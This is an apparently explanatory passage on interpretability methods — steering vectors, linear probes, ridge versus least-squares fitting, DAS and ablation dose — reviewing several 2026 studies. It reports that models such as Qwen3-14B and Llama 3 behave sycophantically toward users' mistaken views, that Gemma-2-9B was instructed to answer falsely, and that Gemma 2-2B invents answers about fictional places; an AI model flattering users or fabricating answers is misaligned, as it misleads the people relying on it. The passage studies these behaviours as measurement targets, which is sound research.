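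Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, matched directions differently, by scaling each one until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They tested a mean difference meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less ready to agree with a user's mistaken view). On average, 320 random directions had 26.5% of its effect. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 with the mean difference had 73%. Beating random directions therefore does not show that a direction is the only effective one, or nearly the only one. These figures cover one behaviour at one layer of one model.

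A dose-response curve helps separate a specific effect from general disruption, because a specific effect should grow with α and reverse when α changes sign. Luo and colleagues measured a change of +4.2 for their vector and −3.9 for its opposite. Random directions, each as likely to point one way as the other, still raised the same measure by 1.1 on average, so part of any increase came simply from disturbing the model.

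Side effects can show that a vector does something other than intended. Luo and colleagues wrote two versions of each question, one where the user states a wrong answer and one where the user states the right answer. They steered two models and scored each in two ways. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong but lowered three of them when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model contradict users in general. A researcher should also check that the steered model still writes fluently and does as well as before on unrelated tasks.

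As with probes, a researcher who tries many layers, directions and strengths needs new prompts for the final test or a correction for the number of tests. The test also needs enough random directions to make a p-value below the chosen level possible. Luo and colleagues first drew 100 from each of three families of control directions. With a correction for three tests, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. No vector could have passed at their chosen level of 0.01, so they increased the number to 320.

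A null result is evidence that the model doesn't use the direction only if there is also evidence that the intervention could have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) steered activations towards a different answer at the position where the model gives its answer. Even there, steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper called the steering experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the direction.

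### Least squares and low-variance directions

How a researcher fits a probe can determine whether it passes the exchange test. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression for properties with continuous values. As a reference, they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction, or small set of directions, whose exchange gives the most accurate output.

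Least squares goes wrong because of how it treats components with little variance. Let λ_i now be the variance of component i over all the examples, and cov_i its sample covariance with the property. The weight on the component is

cov_i / (λ_i + κ),

where κ is the ridge penalty divided by the number of examples, and κ = 0 gives least squares. Even if component i has nothing to do with the property, sampling error gives cov_i a typical size of σ_f√(λ_i/n), where σ_f is the property's standard deviation. The least-squares weight is then about

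σ_f / √(nλ_i),

which grows without limit as the variance shrinks. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, the typical weight is 0.011 on a component with a variance of 1, and 1.1 on a component with a variance of 0.0001. With κ = 1.25, the weights fall to about 0.005 and 0.0001.

Under least squares, each unrelated component adds σ_f/√n to the standard deviation of the score, whatever its variance. Low-variance components therefore harm prediction no more than others, but they dominate the direction of w. An exchange along w then mostly swaps values that hardly differ between inputs.

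Emneby and colleagues first tested this on a small transformer with four layers and 64-dimensional activations, which had learned to predict symbols produced by a process with three hidden states. The best possible prediction depends only on the probabilities of those states given the symbols so far, so the researchers could calculate the correct output after any intervention. They fitted probes for these probabilities to every sequence of one to eight symbols, then steered the activations towards chosen probabilities instead of exchanging components between inputs.

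The second test used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. Each prompt was a name followed by "was born in 19", and the researchers used the model's probabilities for the next digit to compute an expected decade between 0 and 9. For each direction, they swapped the components along it between two people's activations at layer 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the resulting expected decade and the true decade of the person whose component was swapped in.

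| Model and method | Error in reading the property | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
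| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, least squares read the property most accurately but did worst under intervention. In Llama, its loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. As the penalty grew, the ridge direction in Llama turned towards the DAS direction and then away again. The best ridge direction largely ignored the first principal component, even though that component had about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction, so ridge was not simply following variance.

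The ridge and DAS directions only partly control the answer. The root-mean-square error falls from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS. If the birth decades were spread evenly, a model that always answered 4.5 would have an error of 2.9 decades (a loss of 8.25), so the losses alone are weak evidence that the output follows the source. Emneby and colleagues' plot of 400 individual exchanges is stronger evidence. The expected decade mostly moved as the birth years required along the ridge and DAS directions, but hardly moved along the least-squares direction.

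Birth year also appears to be a diffuse signal. Of the 4,096 components at layer 8, 120 had a covariance with birth year more than three standard errors from zero, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Other components may covary with birth year too weakly to detect.

Several limits affect how far the result extends:

- The researchers chose the ridge penalty by its intervention loss, so the good result for ridge partly reflects that choice. They do not report the intervention loss of a ridge probe whose penalty they chose in the usual way, by held-out accuracy.
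- The main results use the same data for fitting and evaluation. In a separate check on Llama with an 80/20 split, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge error was 0.27 on the training data and 0.28 on the held-out data. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have rejected the least-squares probe.
- In the small transformer, least squares still predicted better on held-out sequences, so a held-out test would have missed the problem. But one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the squared weight. A variance that small probably reflects rounding error.
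- An exchange along a direction with a variance of 0.02 moves the activation very little. The paper does not include random directions of equal variance, which would show how much of the failure comes from this alone.
- The theory covers regression on continuous values, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers, and the experiments include only one large model.

The results support regularising a probe before testing it by intervention, but they do not show that every ridge probe finds a direction the model uses.

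### When a learned direction does too much

DAS is a useful reference because it optimises the intervention directly, but a successful intervention can be misinterpreted. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, found a representation that perfectly matched whether one word entails another. Although the intervention worked, closer inspection showed that this representation broke down into representations of the individual words, so the label "entailment" did not fully describe what the intervention exchanged.

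Copying only the part of an activation along a learned direction w can change the output more than copying the whole activation does. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, because g·Δx is a sum over those parts. If copying the whole activation moves the log odds by 1 and copying the part along w moves them by 3, the rest must move them by −2. A large effect along w therefore does not show that w isolates the property especially well.

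Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that the training objective causes most of this excess, because the usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. On film reviews, a DAS direction just before the output of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. Emneby and colleagues trained their Llama direction to reach the source's decade, which also doesn't reward overshooting. Copying the whole activation requires no training, so Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend it as the reference for every learned direction.

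An exchange can also create a combination of components that doesn't occur naturally. Suppose component A differs by 2 between positive and negative reviews but has no effect on later layers, while component B affects the output but is the same in all reviews. Exchanging along the diagonal between A and B moves each by 1. This changes the output, although neither component normally carries sentiment to it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion and suggests removing the part of w that has no effect on later layers, then repeating the exchange. In this example, only B would remain, and the exchange would have no effect because B is the same in all reviews.

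### Overlap with other features

A diffuse direction has weight on many components, and each may also serve other purposes. Suppose the first component of the running example mainly reflects review length and is the only one of the 100 that later layers use. Adding 5δ moves the activation along that component by 1.5 within-class standard deviations, which is enough to change the output. To detect this, a researcher can remove the first component from the steering vector and try steering again. If the effect disappears, it came from that component.

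Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe for truth into the features of a sparse autoencoder. They used Gemma-2-9B, instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features near the top of both flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features from the probe's ranking alone flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. All outputs remained valid answers.

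The shared features have a larger effect partly because the second ranking selects features that influence the answer. On held-out statements, the gap was smaller (12% against 8.5%). The low overlap is more informative because it shows that a probe direction can combine features the model uses with many that hardly affect its answer.

### When removal changes nothing

Projecting out one direction may leave most of a diffuse signal in place. In the running example, projecting out the best probe direction still leaves a separation of 1.5 and an AUROC of 0.85, because that direction is a filter. Projecting out an estimated δ also leaves some signal, as described earlier. So if the model's behaviour doesn't change, the researcher should train a new probe on the altered activations before concluding that the model doesn't use the property.

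In a small experiment that one author posted on a forum in June 2026, the mean difference and a logistic probe both detected sycophancy in a Llama 3 model, and subtracting either direction reduced it. Projecting out the mean difference also reduced it, but projecting out the logistic direction had no clear effect. For refusal, the results varied with the model and the method.

The author also proposed a diagnostic for choosing a direction before the removal test. It compares the plain mean difference with a whitened version computed after removing the largest within-class component. The researcher takes a cosine below 0.80 between the two as a warning that the plain difference mostly reflects a nuisance, and uses the whitened version instead. For sycophancy the cosine was 1.00. However, the author picked the threshold from a gap between 0.55 and 0.92 in the same 22 cases used to evaluate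 it, so its success on those cases is not an independent test. The cosine could also stay high when a nuisance is spread over many components, because the method removes only one.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied a property that a model detects but does not reliably act on. They asked Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Adding the mean difference made it invent answers more often.

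The researchers built a direction from the output vectors of words that typically begin refusals. This direction did make the model decline to answer, but its cosine with the mean difference was only −0.06. They built a second detector in the same way from cautious opening words, and its cosine with the first direction was 0.12. Removing the component along this detector hardly changed the model's next word. But the detector's cosine with the mean difference was only 0.11, so the removal left most of the mean difference in place. This result therefore does not rule out that the model uses the distinction through another direction.

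The angle between a detector and a controlling direction did not predict whether steering would work. For output format, one vector both detected and controlled whether the model put formatting marks around its answers, while none of 100 random directions of equal length had an effect. But a detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to this vector too. Most conditions in the study had only 20 to 55 questions, and names such as "Norlandia" may be recognisable by spelling alone.

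### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also make the effect of removing a signal look smaller. If a later unit normally cancels 40% of a signal's contribution to the output, deleting the signal also removes the cancellation, so the output falls by only 60% of the signal's direct contribution. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this explains the apparent self-repair researchers often see after deleting part of a model.

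They studied pairs of true and false statements that differ in one detail. Suppose a unit has the value a for one statement and a′ for its partner, with midpoint m. Setting the unit to a value v corresponds to a dose of

t = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If a = 5 and a′ = 3, setting the unit to zero is a dose of −4. Setting units to zero can therefore do far more than remove the difference between the statements, and the dose varies from pair to pair. Projecting out a probe direction by setting w·x to zero has the same problem, so setting w·x to the midpoint between the classes is safer.

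In each of four language models, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the model's true-or-false answer. Ahmad and colleagues intervened on these neurons at several strengths and measured how the contributions of later units changed. Within the natural range, from −1 to 1, the contributions changed roughly linearly with the strength of the intervention. They fitted lines to the contributions at three strengths and used them to predict the contributions at two others. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

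A later unit's direction counts as certified if the slope of its line differs reliably from zero after correction for multiple tests. At a false-discovery rate of 5%, 68 of the 81 directions met this criterion, so about three of the 68 may be false positives. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68, so those units opposed the main signal, and opposed it less as it weakened. The other 16 units passed the signal on.

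These directions are individual neurons and directions taken from weight matrices, not trained probes. The researchers selected them because their output vectors favoured or suppressed words related to truth. The main experiments cover a single task. A researcher could test a probe direction in the same way, by exchanging different fractions of its component and measuring the slope of the output.
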